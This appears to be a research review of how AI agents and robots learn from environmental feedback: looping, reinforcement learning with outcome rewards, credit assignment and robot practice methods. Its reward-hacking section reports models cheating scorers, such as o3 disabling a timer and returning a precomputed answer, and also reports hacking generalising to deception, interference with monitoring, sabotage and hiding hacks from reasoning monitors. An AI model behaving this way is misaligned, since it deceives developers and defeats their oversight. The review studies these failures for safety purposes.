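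To find out why summaries increased looping, Chen and colleagues took 300 histories and removed the record of the latest completed call and its result. Qwen3-8B then repeated that call 48.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% when the record was present. In Gumaan's main result, by contrast, a record made repetition more likely. Who chose the call probably explains much of the difference. Gumaan inserted faulty calls that the models were unlikely to write themselves, so the record gave them something new to copy. Chen and colleagues removed calls that the agent had chosen, and without the record it had the same reasons to choose them again. Gumaan's free-running test, in which deletion also led to the most repeats, fits this explanation. Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, may also be better at using a record than Gumaan's models.

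Even so, having the record does not always stop a model from repeating a call. In 25.2% of runs with summaries, Qwen3-8B repeated a call even though its text still contained that call word for word. Chen and colleagues also tried a program that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result instead. In 71.3% of tasks, the model still proposed a call it had already made, about as often as without the program.

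A method called DeLoop therefore trains the model on its own loops. It treats each repeated call as the worse choice and the agent's next non-repeating action as the better one. It trains on these pairs with DPO, using no information about whether the task succeeded. With 8,000 pairs, Qwen3-8B's loop rate fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, and the average number of steps fell from 15.0 to 4.7. Training only on the better actions left the loop rate at 37.7%. Of the repeats that remained after DeLoop, 69.8% returned new information, up from 29.9%, so the model hadn't simply learned never to repeat a call.

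Qwen3-8B's success rate barely changed, rising from 25.1% to 25.9%. Before this training, the model had succeeded in about 32% of runs without a loop and 15% of runs with one. If loops had caused the whole difference, removing nearly all of them should have brought overall success close to 32%. So most loops in this model were probably a sign that the agent was already stuck. Success rose more in the larger models, from 45.1% to 52.3% for Qwen3-14B and from 37.7% to 44.8% for Qwen3-32B, perhaps because they could make better use of the steps they saved.

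A version of Qwen3-8B trained on loops from several environments also looped less in four other sets of tasks. Its success rate rose slightly in two of them and fell slightly in the other two.

### Less accurate observations, better results

If an agent repeats itself because nothing in its text changes, even a false observation might help by breaking the pattern. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) found evidence of this with a mechanical puzzle called the Lockbox. The puzzle has four moving parts, each with two positions, and whether a part can move depends on the positions of the others. The agent must work out these dependencies by trial and error and move a target part within 20 steps.

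Zenkri and Brock had OpenAI's o1 solve a puzzle with a real robot arm by choosing which part to move. The model received either a photograph, a photograph with depth information, or an exact written list of positions. It solved the puzzle in eight of ten trials in each condition, but it took 11 steps to reach that success rate with photographs and 15 with the list. It misjudged the result of an action about 22% of the time with photographs and 5% with the list. Ten trials per condition are too few to establish a difference in speed.

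Zenkri and Brock then tested the effect of errors directly in a simulation, with GPT-4o as the agent and text as its only input. With a set probability, the program reported the opposite of what an action had done, while the puzzle behaved normally. They ran 30 trials at each of seven error rates from 0% to 60%.

With accurate reports, GPT-4o solved the puzzle in 7 of 30 trials (23.3%). Its success rate peaked at about 2.85 times that, or roughly 20 of 30, when 40% of the reports were false. The difference is unlikely to be chance, although 30 trials per level are too few to establish exactly where the peak lies. If an action is equally likely to work or fail, a report that is wrong 40% of the time carries only about 0.03 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for an accurate report, so the agent did best when the reports contained almost no information about its actions.

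False reports probably helped by interrupting the agent's loops. When a part doesn't move, an accurate report gives the agent the same description as before, and the agent tends to try the same sequence again. With accurate reports, about 80% of trials contained a repeated sequence of three or more actions. This share fell by about 26% at the best error rate and rose again at higher ones. However, the evidence for this mechanism is a correlation. A comparison with an agent that picked parts at random would show how much of the gain required any feedback.

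A strategy modelled on how people solve such puzzles used the exact list of positions and succeeded every time, so the results don't show that accurate observations are harmful in themselves. The fault was in how the language models used the information. A deliberate rule for trying new actions would be a better remedy than false reports. Zenkri and Brock tested only OpenAI models on one puzzle layout, and they note that those models are no longer the state of the art. Because they used o1 on the robot and GPT-4o in the simulation, they treat the simulation as evidence for a plausible mechanism, not as a direct explanation of the robot's results.

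### Research agents and their own results

An agent that runs its own experiments receives real results, but it must interpret them before choosing its next step. This is easier when success is a single number. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher, and an evaluation server scored their attempts. The agents recovered 97% of the gap between the weak teacher and the strong model's full ability, compared with 23% for two human researchers. But the agents had worked with small models, and when Anthropic applied their best method to one of its production models, the improvement was not statistically significant.

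Open-ended research provides no such score. Researchers at Princeton and their colleagues gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, six days and thousands of dollars to spend. The original authors rejected both resulting papers. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, written by members of the team, the agents' own AI reviewers had already raised many of the objections the experts later made. The agents added caveats to their findings, but neither fundamentally changed its approach after the first day. They could also monitor their spending and were encouraged to use the whole budget, yet both runs ended hours before the deadline with more than half of the budget for model calls unspent. This evidence comes from only two cases, and the human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers.

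Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* reports more mixed results from a larger project, in which 936 agents each led a study over 12 weeks. The agents often corrected their own early claims in public, and in a blind comparison their papers scored higher than recent human preprints on how well the claims matched the evidence. But when the evaluation used only a paper's text, agents often overstated null findings and overlooked errors in their code. Running the code and data exposed flaws that a review of the text had missed. The research team expects stronger models to make fewer coding and execution errors, but argues that drawing durable conclusions still depends on human researchers.

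## Training experiments: software agents rewarded by outcomes

In most of the experiments so far, the model received feedback as text while its parameters stayed fixed, so the feedback could change the current attempt but not later ones. Training on outcome rewards has a lasting effect because it changes the parameters. In this form of reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task, a program scores the result in the environment, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make successful behaviour more common. For software agents, the score usually depends on whether the tests passed, the answer was right or a simulated purchase matched the request.

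### How an outcome changes the policy

One round of training has five steps:

1. The policy attempts the same task several times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ.
2. Each attempt runs to its end in its own copy of the environment.
3. A program scores each result, for example 1 if all the tests pass and 0 if any fails.
4. The training procedure compares each score with the group's average.
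5. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

The next round starts from the adjusted policy. In a widely used version called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an attempt with score *r* has the advantage

A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Suppose a coding agent makes eight attempts to repair the function that misreads dates, and two pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each pass has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Every word the agent wrote in a passing attempt, including its commands, becomes somewhat more likely in that context. The update excludes error messages and other text from the environment, because the agent didn't write them. GRPO also limits how far one round can move the probability of any word, so that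 a lucky group doesn't change the policy too much.

The rarer result has the larger effect per attempt. If seven attempts pass and one fails, the failure has an advantage of −2.65 and each pass only +0.38. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time produces eight failures in 92% of groups, while at a 50% success rate all eight results match in fewer than 1% of groups. Developers therefore need tasks that the model already solves some of the time.

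### From proofs and answers to multi-step tasks

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) cites Google DeepMind's AlphaProof as an early success. AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Chinese company DeepSeek applied a similar approach to a general language model, DeepSeek-R1, which it released in January 2025. The model was trained on mathematics and programming problems for which a program could check the final answer, and DeepSeek reported that it developed problem-solving strategies without being explicitly taught them.

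An agent in a game or on a website receives an observation after every action, whereas a model solving a mathematics problem may write thousands of words before the environment responds, once, at the end. In *Learning from Environmental Feedback*, Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026) compare methods for training such agents in ALFWorld, the text game about household chores, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site with more than 1.1 million products, where the agent has to find and buy an item that fits a request.

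Without training, Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, completed 14.8% of ALFWorld tasks and 7.8% of WebShop tasks. After training with GRPO, it completed 83.3% and 75.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much more capable general model, completed 60.3% and 35.9% from a prompt alone. Training with outcome rewards can more than make up for a weaker starting model in the environment used for training, but this comparison doesn't show that the small model became a better agent elsewhere.

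### Sharing one score among many actions

GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same advantage, although some actions contribute far more to the result than others. Working out how much each action contributed is called the credit assignment problem.

In the group of eight repairs, suppose the agent opened the calling file in both passing attempts and in one failure. The advantages for that action add up to 2 × 1.73 − 0.58, or about 2.9, so training reinforces it. Suppose the agent also listed the same directory twice in one pass and three failures. Those advantages add up to zero, which is correct for a useless action. But if the repeated listing had occurred by chance in both passes and two failures, its total would be 2.3, and training would reinforce it almost as strongly as the useful action. Such accidents average out over many groups. Longer attempts require more groups because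 each score covers more irrelevant actions.

Some methods reduce the problem by comparing actions taken in similar situations in different attempts. GiGPO, for example, still gets all its information about success from the reward, but it can judge individual steps. Huo and colleagues add information from the environment's immediate responses. Their method, Environmental Feedback-based Credit Assignment (EFCA), starts with the ordinary return for step *t*, which is the sum of all later rewards, with distant ones discounted:

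Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

It then multiplies this return by a weight:

wₜ = clip(1 + λCₜ, w_min, w_max).

The credit score Cₜ has two parts. The first is +1 if the response matches a listed phrase that signals progress, such as "You pick up", −1 if it matches one that signals failure, such as "Nothing happens", and zero otherwise. The second part depends on the last few responses. It is −1 if all of them signalled failure, and a smaller penalty applies if none signalled progress. The constant λ sets the strength of the adjustment, and the clip keeps the weight within fixed limits.

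For example, a successful attempt might consist of ten actions, with a reward of 1 at the end and γ at 0.95. The third action achieves nothing and the fourth picks up the right mug. Their ordinary returns are 0.70 and 0.74, so they receive nearly equal credit. With weights of 0.5 and 1.5, the returns become 0.35 and 1.10.

Because the weight multiplies the return, an agent that repeatedly opens and closes a drawer to collect encouraging messages earns nothing unless it also finishes the task. This also limits what the agent can learn from failure. If the only reward is a final zero, every return in the attempt is zero, so no weight can distinguish useful actions from useless ones.

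The table gives success rates in percent for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. GraphGPO is another recent step-level method.

| Training | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 14.8 | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| GRPO | 77.9 | 83.3 | 71.4 | 75.0 |
| GiGPO | 90.9 | 94.3 | 73.8 | 78.4 |
| GraphGPO | 92.7 | 95.3 | 78.7 | 80.3 |
| EFCA | 95.3 | 96.0 | 75.9 | 78.9 |

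EFCA beat GRPO by 17.5 and 12.7 points on ALFWorld and by about 4 points on WebShop. But GiGPO had already gained 13.0 and 10.9 points on ALFWorld without using the messages, so most of the improvement came from judging steps separately. The messages probably added something in ALFWorld, which describes the effect of each action in stock phrases. On WebShop, GraphGPO succeeded more often than EFCA. Huo and colleagues took the other methods' results from earlier papers instead of rerunning them, so gaps of two or three points may partly reflect differences in set-up.

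### Learning from the explanation of a failure

A program that doesn't compile scores 0, and so does one that compiles but gives the wrong date. The compiler's message would tell the agent which mistake it had made, but ordinary outcome training uses only the score to update the policy. Shi, Chen and colleagues, in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, describe a Microsoft method that also trains on what the agent does with the message:

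1. The model attempts the task and receives a score and written feedback from the environment.
2. If the attempt went badly, the model writes a reflection on how to improve, using the feedback and a memory of earlier reflections that helped.
3. It tries again with the reflection in its text and receives a new score.
4. The training procedure selects second attempts that worked.
5. It trains the model to produce them directly from the original task, without the first attempt or the reflection.

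The last step removes the need for reflection when people use the finished model. Shi and colleagues report that the method consistently beat standard reinforcement learning on reasoning and tool-use tasks. The gains were largest when the agent started with few instructions and had to learn the environment's rules by interacting with it.

Huang and colleagues found that models often change correct answers to wrong ones when they review them without outside information. Here the reflection draws on the environment's response, and a second score filters out bad revisions before the model learns from them. A plausible but mistaken reflection wastes an attempt and does little other damage. As with self-correction, a fair comparison must account for the extra attempts.

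### When training narrows what an agent tries

Outcome training can only reinforce attempts that the policy makes. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in puzzles unfamiliar to the models, including Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, and FrozenLake, where the player crosses a grid without falling into a hole. The models received each board as a block of symbols. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-1.5B solved a board in a single attempt and in at least one of eight attempts.

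| Training | Sokoban, one attempt | Sokoban, eight | FrozenLake, one attempt | FrozenLake, eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3% | 47.3% | 17.2% | 49.2% |
| Outcome rewards | 25.6% | 34.0% | 22.1% | 30.7% |
| Outcome rewards, with coordinates | 52.7% | 53.9% | 27.6% | 34.8% |
| Prediction first, then outcome rewards with coordinates | 59.8% | 69.5% | 70.9% | 75.0% |

After ordinary outcome training, the model solved more Sokoban boards with one attempt than before, but fewer with eight. Its success rate with one attempt was 25.6%. If all boards were equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have solved about 91% of them within eight attempts. It solved only 34.0%, which means that it kept solving the same boards and failing on the others in much the same way. In ALFWorld and WebShop, whose descriptions resemble ordinary text, success rates with one attempt and with eight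 both rose during training.

Eight-attempt success fell on FrozenLake for all four small models in the experiment but rose on Sokoban for two of them.

Chen and colleagues tried two remedies. They added the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets to each observation, which accounts for most of the improvement on Sokoban. They also had the model explore, describing the current board and the next one before each move, then replaced its descriptions with the true boards and trained it on the corrected text before outcome training began. This training accounts for most of the gain on FrozenLake. Every move, even in a failed attempt, provides information about how the environment works that a final score of zero leaves out.

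When Chen and colleagues instead gave the model an extra reward for accurate predictions during outcome training, it solved 44.5% of Sokoban boards and 37.7% of FrozenLake boards in one attempt. They suggest that the prediction reward interfered with the outcome reward. All the trained models had at most 3 billion parameters, and fewer environments may be unfamiliar to larger models.

### Should rewards come from consequences?

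In a chapter for the MIT Press book *Designing an Intelligence*, Silver and Sutton argue more broadly that agents should learn mainly from their own experience, over months or years, instead of from human examples and ratings.

Silver and Sutton object to ratings because raters usually pick the better of two answers before anyone has acted on either. They call this prejudgement and argue that it puts a ceiling on performance, because an agent can't discover a strategy whose value the rater fails to appreciate. They propose grounded rewards, which measure consequences. A health assistant's reward could depend on its user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor's on exam results. People can also supply grounded rewards, for example by reporting whether a cake they ate tasted good. An expert's opinion of the recipe wouldn't count, because it is only a prediction.

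The argument for rewarding outcomes rather than human ratings is strongest when a good strategy looks bad in advance. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, learned from the results of games against itself and found strategies for chess and Go that changed how people play. Human ratings of its early moves might have discouraged some of these strategies. Ratings are less limiting where people can recognise a good answer that they could not have written, because they can then raise a policy above the raters' own level.

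A reward can come from the real world and still fail to produce what its designer wanted. A software tutor rewarded for a student's Spanish exam result can raise the score by teaching Spanish, but also by drilling past papers, steering the student to an easier exam or obtaining the questions beforehand. The result comes from the environment, but it is still a proxy objective because a person decided in advance to use the exam as the measure.

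Silver and Sutton anticipate part of this problem. In their sketch, a neural network combines many environmental signals into one reward, and the user's reported satisfaction gradually adjusts the combination. If an agent starts to pursue a signal in a harmful way, people notice and the reward changes. They compare this to the way people revise the goals they set each other, and concede that their approach offers "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

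The sketch has two difficulties. The first is that adjusting the mixture helps only if some mixture leads to the intended behaviour, and a capable agent may find an unwanted way to satisfy each one. The agent can also influence the satisfaction signal, for example by hiding a mistake from the user. The second is that correction comes after the fact. It works when people can see the failure and undo it, which is how developers fix most faulty rewards now. An agent that plans well enough could anticipate correction and behave well until correction no longer matters. Silver and Sutton accept that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods. They also argue that an agent can observe people's distress and adapt to it, but this requires a reward that makes the agent avoid the distress itself, not just signs of it.

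Contrasting experience with human judgement also leaves out much of how people learn. Shi and colleagues point out that people who work together rarely improve from success or failure alone, but also talk through what went wrong. A colleague can explain that the date format differs between two files, which might take dozens of failed attempts to infer from scores. Silver and Sutton allow for this in a footnote, where they note that a dog learns entirely from experience, although its experience includes people. Under that broad definition, an explanation is another observation. The practical question is how to train on explanations, since a single number can't represent their content.

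### Passing the test without solving the task

Reward hacking means scoring well on a training or test signal without doing what the signal was meant to reward. An agent may write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers, or it may change the program that does the scoring. The tests did pass, so the feedback is real, but it covers only part of what the developers wanted.

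Outcome training reinforces cheating that earns a pass in the same way as an honest solution. Suppose a policy solves a task honestly in 20% of attempts and cheats its way to a pass in 1%. If training raises all passing attempts in the same proportion until nearly every attempt passes, about 5% of attempts will be cheats. On a harder task, where honest solutions and cheats each start at 1% of attempts, about half of attempts will be cheats, with the same pass rate of nearly 100%.

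*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, measured how often OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reward hacked in tests. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and occurred in every run of one task. METR suggests the rate was higher on RE-Bench because o3 could read the whole scoring function, or because the tasks were harder. In one case, o3 was asked to write a fast program. Its program instead found the correct answer that the scorer had already computed, returned it and disabled the timing.

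Some hacks probably went undetected. METR tested two detection methods on runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A search for unusually high scores found three hacks and an AI monitor found four, but only two appeared on both lists.

Ignorance of the user's wishes doesn't explain all of this behaviour. After o3 had planned the hack of the timed program, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks it reliably answered yes. Changing the instructions made little difference on one task, which METR ran 20 times with each wording. The model planned a hack in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when told not to cheat, 95% when asked to use only methods the designer probably intended, and 70% when told that medical researchers would use the result. With so few runs, these differences are within the range of chance.

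METR's scores were not used to train o3, so o3 received no reward for hacking in these tests. METR interprets the hacking as a habit that was rewarded in similar training environments. That is a reasonable inference, but METR did not observe the training.

### Rates in 2026

Reward hacking has remained common in newer models. METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model it had tested with the same agent program. The cheating made it hard to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, a figure beyond the range where METR considers the test reliable.

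*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects other measurements. Rogero wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of the dangers of advanced AI. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack an early version of the MirrorCode test about 80% of the time. The software company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of real programming problems. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

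The first percentage counts attempts on a single test, including unsuccessful ones, while the second counts only successes. A working programmer might also sensibly look up a published fix, although doing so defeats a test of problem-solving. Cursor's result is compatible with Engländer and colleagues' finding that agents often ignored a complete solution planted in front of them. That study tested weaker models and planted files that the agents had no reason to expect, whereas an agent that searches for an answer is likely to use it if it finds one.

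It is also unclear whether more capable models hack more. Rogero reports that they generally did in two sets of tests, with one company's models as the exception in each, but hacked less in a third. Task difficulty may explain some of the disagreement. One benchmark showed that models that behave properly on standard tasks may start hacking on harder versions, as expected if hacking spreads most easily when models rarely succeed honestly.

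### Effects beyond the hacked task

A model that learns to exploit a test may also start to misbehave in other ways. In a November 2025 study that Rogero summarises, Anthropic found that learning to reward hack sharply increased other unwanted behaviour, including deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested the model only in conversation could have concluded that the problem was gone.

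OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception in AI models, looked for a related change in o3. They fine-tuned the model to hold various beliefs about what its users and developers wanted and what the grading program rewarded, then tested what it did when human instructions conflicted with the grader. The model strongly favoured the grader, and more so as its training progressed. This suggests that it had learned to pursue the score itself, not only particular tricks that raised it.

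Punishing every hack that a monitor detects still rewards the hacks it misses. Rogero cites evidence that models trained against a monitor of their written reasoning can keep hacking while concealing it in that reasoning. METR prefers to use monitors to find the flaw in the scoring program and then repair it, so that the exploit no longer earns a reward. This reduces hacking without teaching concealment, but developers rarely find every flaw. When Qwen's developers blocked some commands that gave access to solutions on the code-sharing site GitHub, agents tried others.

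Anthropic had more success against the wider effects with inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt says that reward hacking is acceptable. The model may still exploit the tests, but doing so no longer breaks its instructions, so training doesn't reinforce disobedience along with the exploit. Researchers don't fully understand why this works. Later work found gaps in the protection, and Anthropic recommends the method only as one defence among several.

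### Outcomes that no program can check

Many tasks have no equivalent of a test suite. A research paper can be clear but wrong, and advice can please someone but harm them years later. Developers can train on ratings from people or another model instead, but the agent can then earn reward by convincing the judge. METR expects this to produce its own forms of reward hacking. These may be harder to detect because nobody can compare the rating with a known answer.

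Even when an outcome exists, it may be too slow or too noisy to train on. Suppose half of all students pass a language exam with ordinary tutoring and 55% pass with a better method. To detect the difference reliably, an experimenter would have to enrol about 1,600 students for each method and wait months for the results. Silver and Sutton acknowledge this delay in physical and medical research and think it may usefully slow AI self-improvement.

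Group comparison also requires attempts that start from the same point. This is possible with a code repository, which a program can copy eight times, but not with a student, who can't return to what they knew before the first lesson. Developers can instead train the tutor on simulated students, which are inexpensive and can be reset for each attempt. The reward then measures how well the tutor teaches simulated students, and only results from real students can show whether it teaches them well too.

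## Training experiments: robots that learn from their own attempts

Each attempt by a physical robot takes time and wears the hardware, and somebody usually has to put everything back afterwards. Methods that compare groups of attempts at the same task, such as GRPO, are therefore easier to use in simulators. The Zioneer Robot Team's *Z-1* (2026), for example, used GRPO to raise success on 24 simulated household tasks by 13.2 percentage points, to 80.6%. On real robots, developers need the robot to learn more from each attempt, and they start with a policy that already succeeds some of the time.

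### Learning from demonstrations

That policy is usually a vision-language-action model (VLA). Its developers start with a model already trained on images and text, then train it on recordings of people operating robots by remote control. The robotics company Physical Intelligence uses tens of thousands of hours of such recordings. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's π0.6 model outputs 50 actions at a time, enough for one second of movement. The robot executes perhaps the first 20 before it observes again.

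This training is a form of behaviour cloning, so small mistakes can lead the robot into situations that the recordings don't cover. According to Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025), demonstrations alone can easily produce a robot that succeeds half the time, but very rarely produce one that succeeds every time.

Demonstrations also limit speed. When people plugged in an Ethernet cable by remote control, the median attempt took 146 control steps, or about 2.9 seconds, according to Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026). The model trained on demonstrations took 228 steps, or about 4.6 seconds. It often approached the port, backed away, adjusted its position and tried again.

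The robot's own attempts contain the situations that the demonstrations lack. But a policy trained to copy all those attempts would learn to repeat its mistakes, so the developers need a way to tell good actions from bad ones.

### How RECAP works

Physical Intelligence's answer is RECAP (RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies), which Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) introduced in *π\*0.6*. The conference version, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), followed at Robotics: Science and Systems in July 2026. One round of RECAP has four steps:

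1. The robot attempts the task many times. A person labels each attempt as a success or failure, and in some attempts an expert takes over by remote control to correct a mistake.
2. The developers train a value function on all the data collected so far. It predicts how much longer the robot will take to succeed, based on the camera images and the instruction.
3. They use these predictions to calculate whether each recorded action did better or worse than expected.
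4. They train the VLA on all the recorded actions and add a text label to its input, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", for each one.

During deployment, the program always gives the model the positive label, so the model produces the kind of action that had this label in training.

The reward is −1 for every step before the last. The last step earns 0 if the attempt succeeded and a large penalty if it failed. In a successful attempt, the value is therefore minus the number of steps remaining. The developers divide this value by the maximum length of an attempt at that task to get a scale from −1 to 0, where 0 means the task is complete.

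If *V* is the value function and *o*ₜ the observation at step *t*, the advantage of an action is

A = (rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁) + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ).

During practice, RECAP uses *n* = 50, or one second of movement. Suppose attempts at a task last at most 1,000 steps and the value is −0.40, which means that the robot is expected to need another 400 steps. Over the next 50 steps, which cost 0.05, the value rises to −0.30. The advantage is then

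−0.05 + (−0.30) − (−0.40) = +0.05.

The robot got 100 steps closer to success in 50 steps, so it saved 50. If it had fumbled and the value had stayed at −0.40, the advantage would have been −0.05. If it had dropped the object and the value had fallen to −0.55, the advantage would have been −0.20.

Unlike GRPO, RECAP can evaluate each part of an attempt separately. If an espresso robot grips the portafilter (the handled basket for ground coffee) at a bad angle, the problem may only appear later, when the robot tries to lock the portafilter into the machine. If the value function has learned to recognise the bad grip, its prediction falls when the grip happens, so RECAP attributes the failure to the grip.

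An action receives the positive label only if its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task. Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from new attempts passed. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they let only about 10% pass, because the starting policy was reliable but slow. An expert's corrections always receive the positive label, on the assumption that they are good.

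RECAP keeps failed attempts in the training data, and the value function learns from them to recognise failure. Good actions within a failed attempt can still be labelled positive, while bad actions stay in the data with a negative label. Amin and colleagues contrast this with methods that weight each action by its advantage, which make little or no use of much of the data.

Suppose 20% of the recorded grasps in a given situation are fast and 80% are slow, and that 75% of the fast ones and 25% of the slow ones carry the positive label. Fast grasps labelled positive then make up 15% of the total, and slow ones labelled positive make up 20%. A model given the positive label would therefore choose a fast grasp 15/35 of the time, or about 43%, up from 20%. But if the recordings contained no fast grasps, the labels could not favour them. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that RECAP explores little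 and relies on random variation and human corrections to find new solutions.

The labels also depend on a learned prediction, which may be wrong. After each round, the developers retrain the value function with the outcomes of the new attempts, so errors that affect those attempts may show up. They also restart the VLA from its original pretrained version each time, which helped keep it from drifting over several rounds.

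### RECAP's results

Amin and colleagues compared the final model with a version trained only on demonstrations of the task. Throughput is the number of successful completions per hour, so it depends on both speed and reliability.

| Task and time limit | Attempts collected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts, 200 s | 600, without corrections | Throughput up 50%, success above 90% |
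| Folding varied laundry, tested on a button-up shirt, 500 s | 450, plus 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Making a double espresso, 200 s | 414, plus 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Assembling, labelling and stacking a box, 600 s | 1,200, plus 720 with corrections | Throughput doubled, with about 90% success at folding and at labelling |

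The T-shirt result is the best evidence that a robot can improve from its own attempts, because no expert corrected the robot during practice. On the other tasks, the new data mixed the robot's own actions with an expert's, so the gains can't be credited to either alone. Throughput on the box task fell after the first round of practice and rose well above its starting level only after the second.

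In another test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often got this wrong. After two rounds, it succeeded 97% of the time. According to the paper's main text, the robot learned this without corrections, but the appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections, so it isn't clear that practice alone fixed the problem.

RECAP also beat two other training methods on the T-shirt task. Advantage-weighted regression, which copies actions more strongly the higher their advantage, succeeded reasonably often but produced slower movements. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method, was stable only when each update was very small, and it improved little. All three methods used the data collected for RECAP, which Amin and colleagues consider a slight advantage for the other two because the data came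 from good policies. However, PPO normally learns from fresh attempts by the policy it is training, so the test shows that it performs poorly with a fixed dataset but is weaker evidence of how it would perform with fresh attempts.

The company also had one robot make espresso drinks for 13 hours straight and another fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. These runs show that the robots can keep working for hours under realistic conditions, but they included no other policy for comparison.

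### Practising one hard step

RECAP retrains the whole VLA after hundreds of attempts. RL Token, which Physical Intelligence released in March 2026, instead improves one difficult step of a task within hours. The VLA stays fixed. An added network compresses its internal representation of the scene into a short list of numbers, the "RL token", which a much smaller policy uses to edit the VLA's proposed movements. A second small network, the critic, estimates how likely an edited movement is to lead to success. Training minimises

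−Q(x, a) + β‖a − ã‖²,

where *Q* is the critic's estimate, *x* the RL token and the robot's own position, *a* the edited movement and *ã* the VLA's proposal. The constant β penalises large edits. Without this penalty, the small policy would have to search the whole space of possible movements, and Xu and colleagues found that removing it caused the largest drop in performance of any change they tested.

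Researchers tried the method on four precise tasks: driving a small screw, fastening a zip tie, plugging in an Ethernet cable, and plugging in a charger. Practice produced between 15 minutes and 5 hours of robot data per task. The hardest step became up to three times as fast, and success on the screw task rose from 20% to 65%.

On the Ethernet task, the trained policy needed a median of 66 steps, or 1.3 seconds, and half of its attempts were faster than every human demonstration. It learned to press the connector against the port and wiggle it, which nobody had demonstrated. Training took two hours in total, including 15 minutes of robot data. The success rate did not rise, because the original model already plugged in the cable reliably. Two competing methods reached a similar success rate but gained less speed.

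*From Pretraining to Proficiency* by Su, Yang and colleagues (2026) applies the same idea to tasks with several weak points. A long task succeeds only if every step does. If four steps each work 95% of the time and a fifth works 50% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 41% of the time. Improving the fifth step to 90% through practice raises that to about 73%, while perfecting the other four would raise it only to 50%.

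Su and colleagues' method, PARTS, trains a separate small policy for each weak step and rewards it based on that step's own result. A robot that inserts an earbud correctly therefore gets credit even if it later fails to close the case. People identify the weak steps and define success for each. Coding agents then write programs that decide when to switch policies and whether an attempt has worked.

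Success at moving a cable from one router to another rose from 50% to 95% after 29 minutes of practice. After 17 minutes of practice, a robot sorting LEGO bricks placed 82% of them before the deadline, up from 54%. The paper also reports a rise from 32% to 61% on its two-armed robot, but this seems to average the share of bricks sorted with the success rate on the earbud task. If so, earbud success rose from 10% to 40%, which fits the paper's statement that it quadrupled. With 20 trials per policy, that is a rise from two successes to eight, which chance could still explain, while the cable result is much clearer.

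### Choosing what to practise

A robot that practises only one task needs a suitable starting scene for every attempt. FIND, described in Fang, Li and colleagues' (2026) *Find Something You Can't Do*, avoids most scene resets by choosing a next task that suits the scene left by the last one. Its eight tasks form reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer or hanging up a mug and taking it down.

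Before each attempt, a vision-language model identifies which tasks are possible. The program then picks one with probability proportional to its recent failure rate. If opening the drawer works 90% of the time, stacking cubes 70% and hanging the mug 40%, it picks them 10%, 30% and 60% of the time. Afterwards, the model compares pictures from before and after the attempt to judge whether it succeeded. In a separate check, its judgments matched human labels on all 100 pairs of pictures.

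Over five training runs, average success rose from 55% to 71.9%, as judged by people. The 71.9% figure comes from 800 final test attempts, far more than in most experiments of this kind. The gain was much smaller when the program stopped favouring weak tasks. It was also smaller when the robot applied every learned correction instead of only those the critic expected to help.

In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts. People had to step in 30 times to fix the scene, mostly because the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position, and the longest stretch without help lasted 48 minutes. The method also depends on pairing each task with one that reverses it, so it can't be used for irreversible tasks such as cracking an egg.

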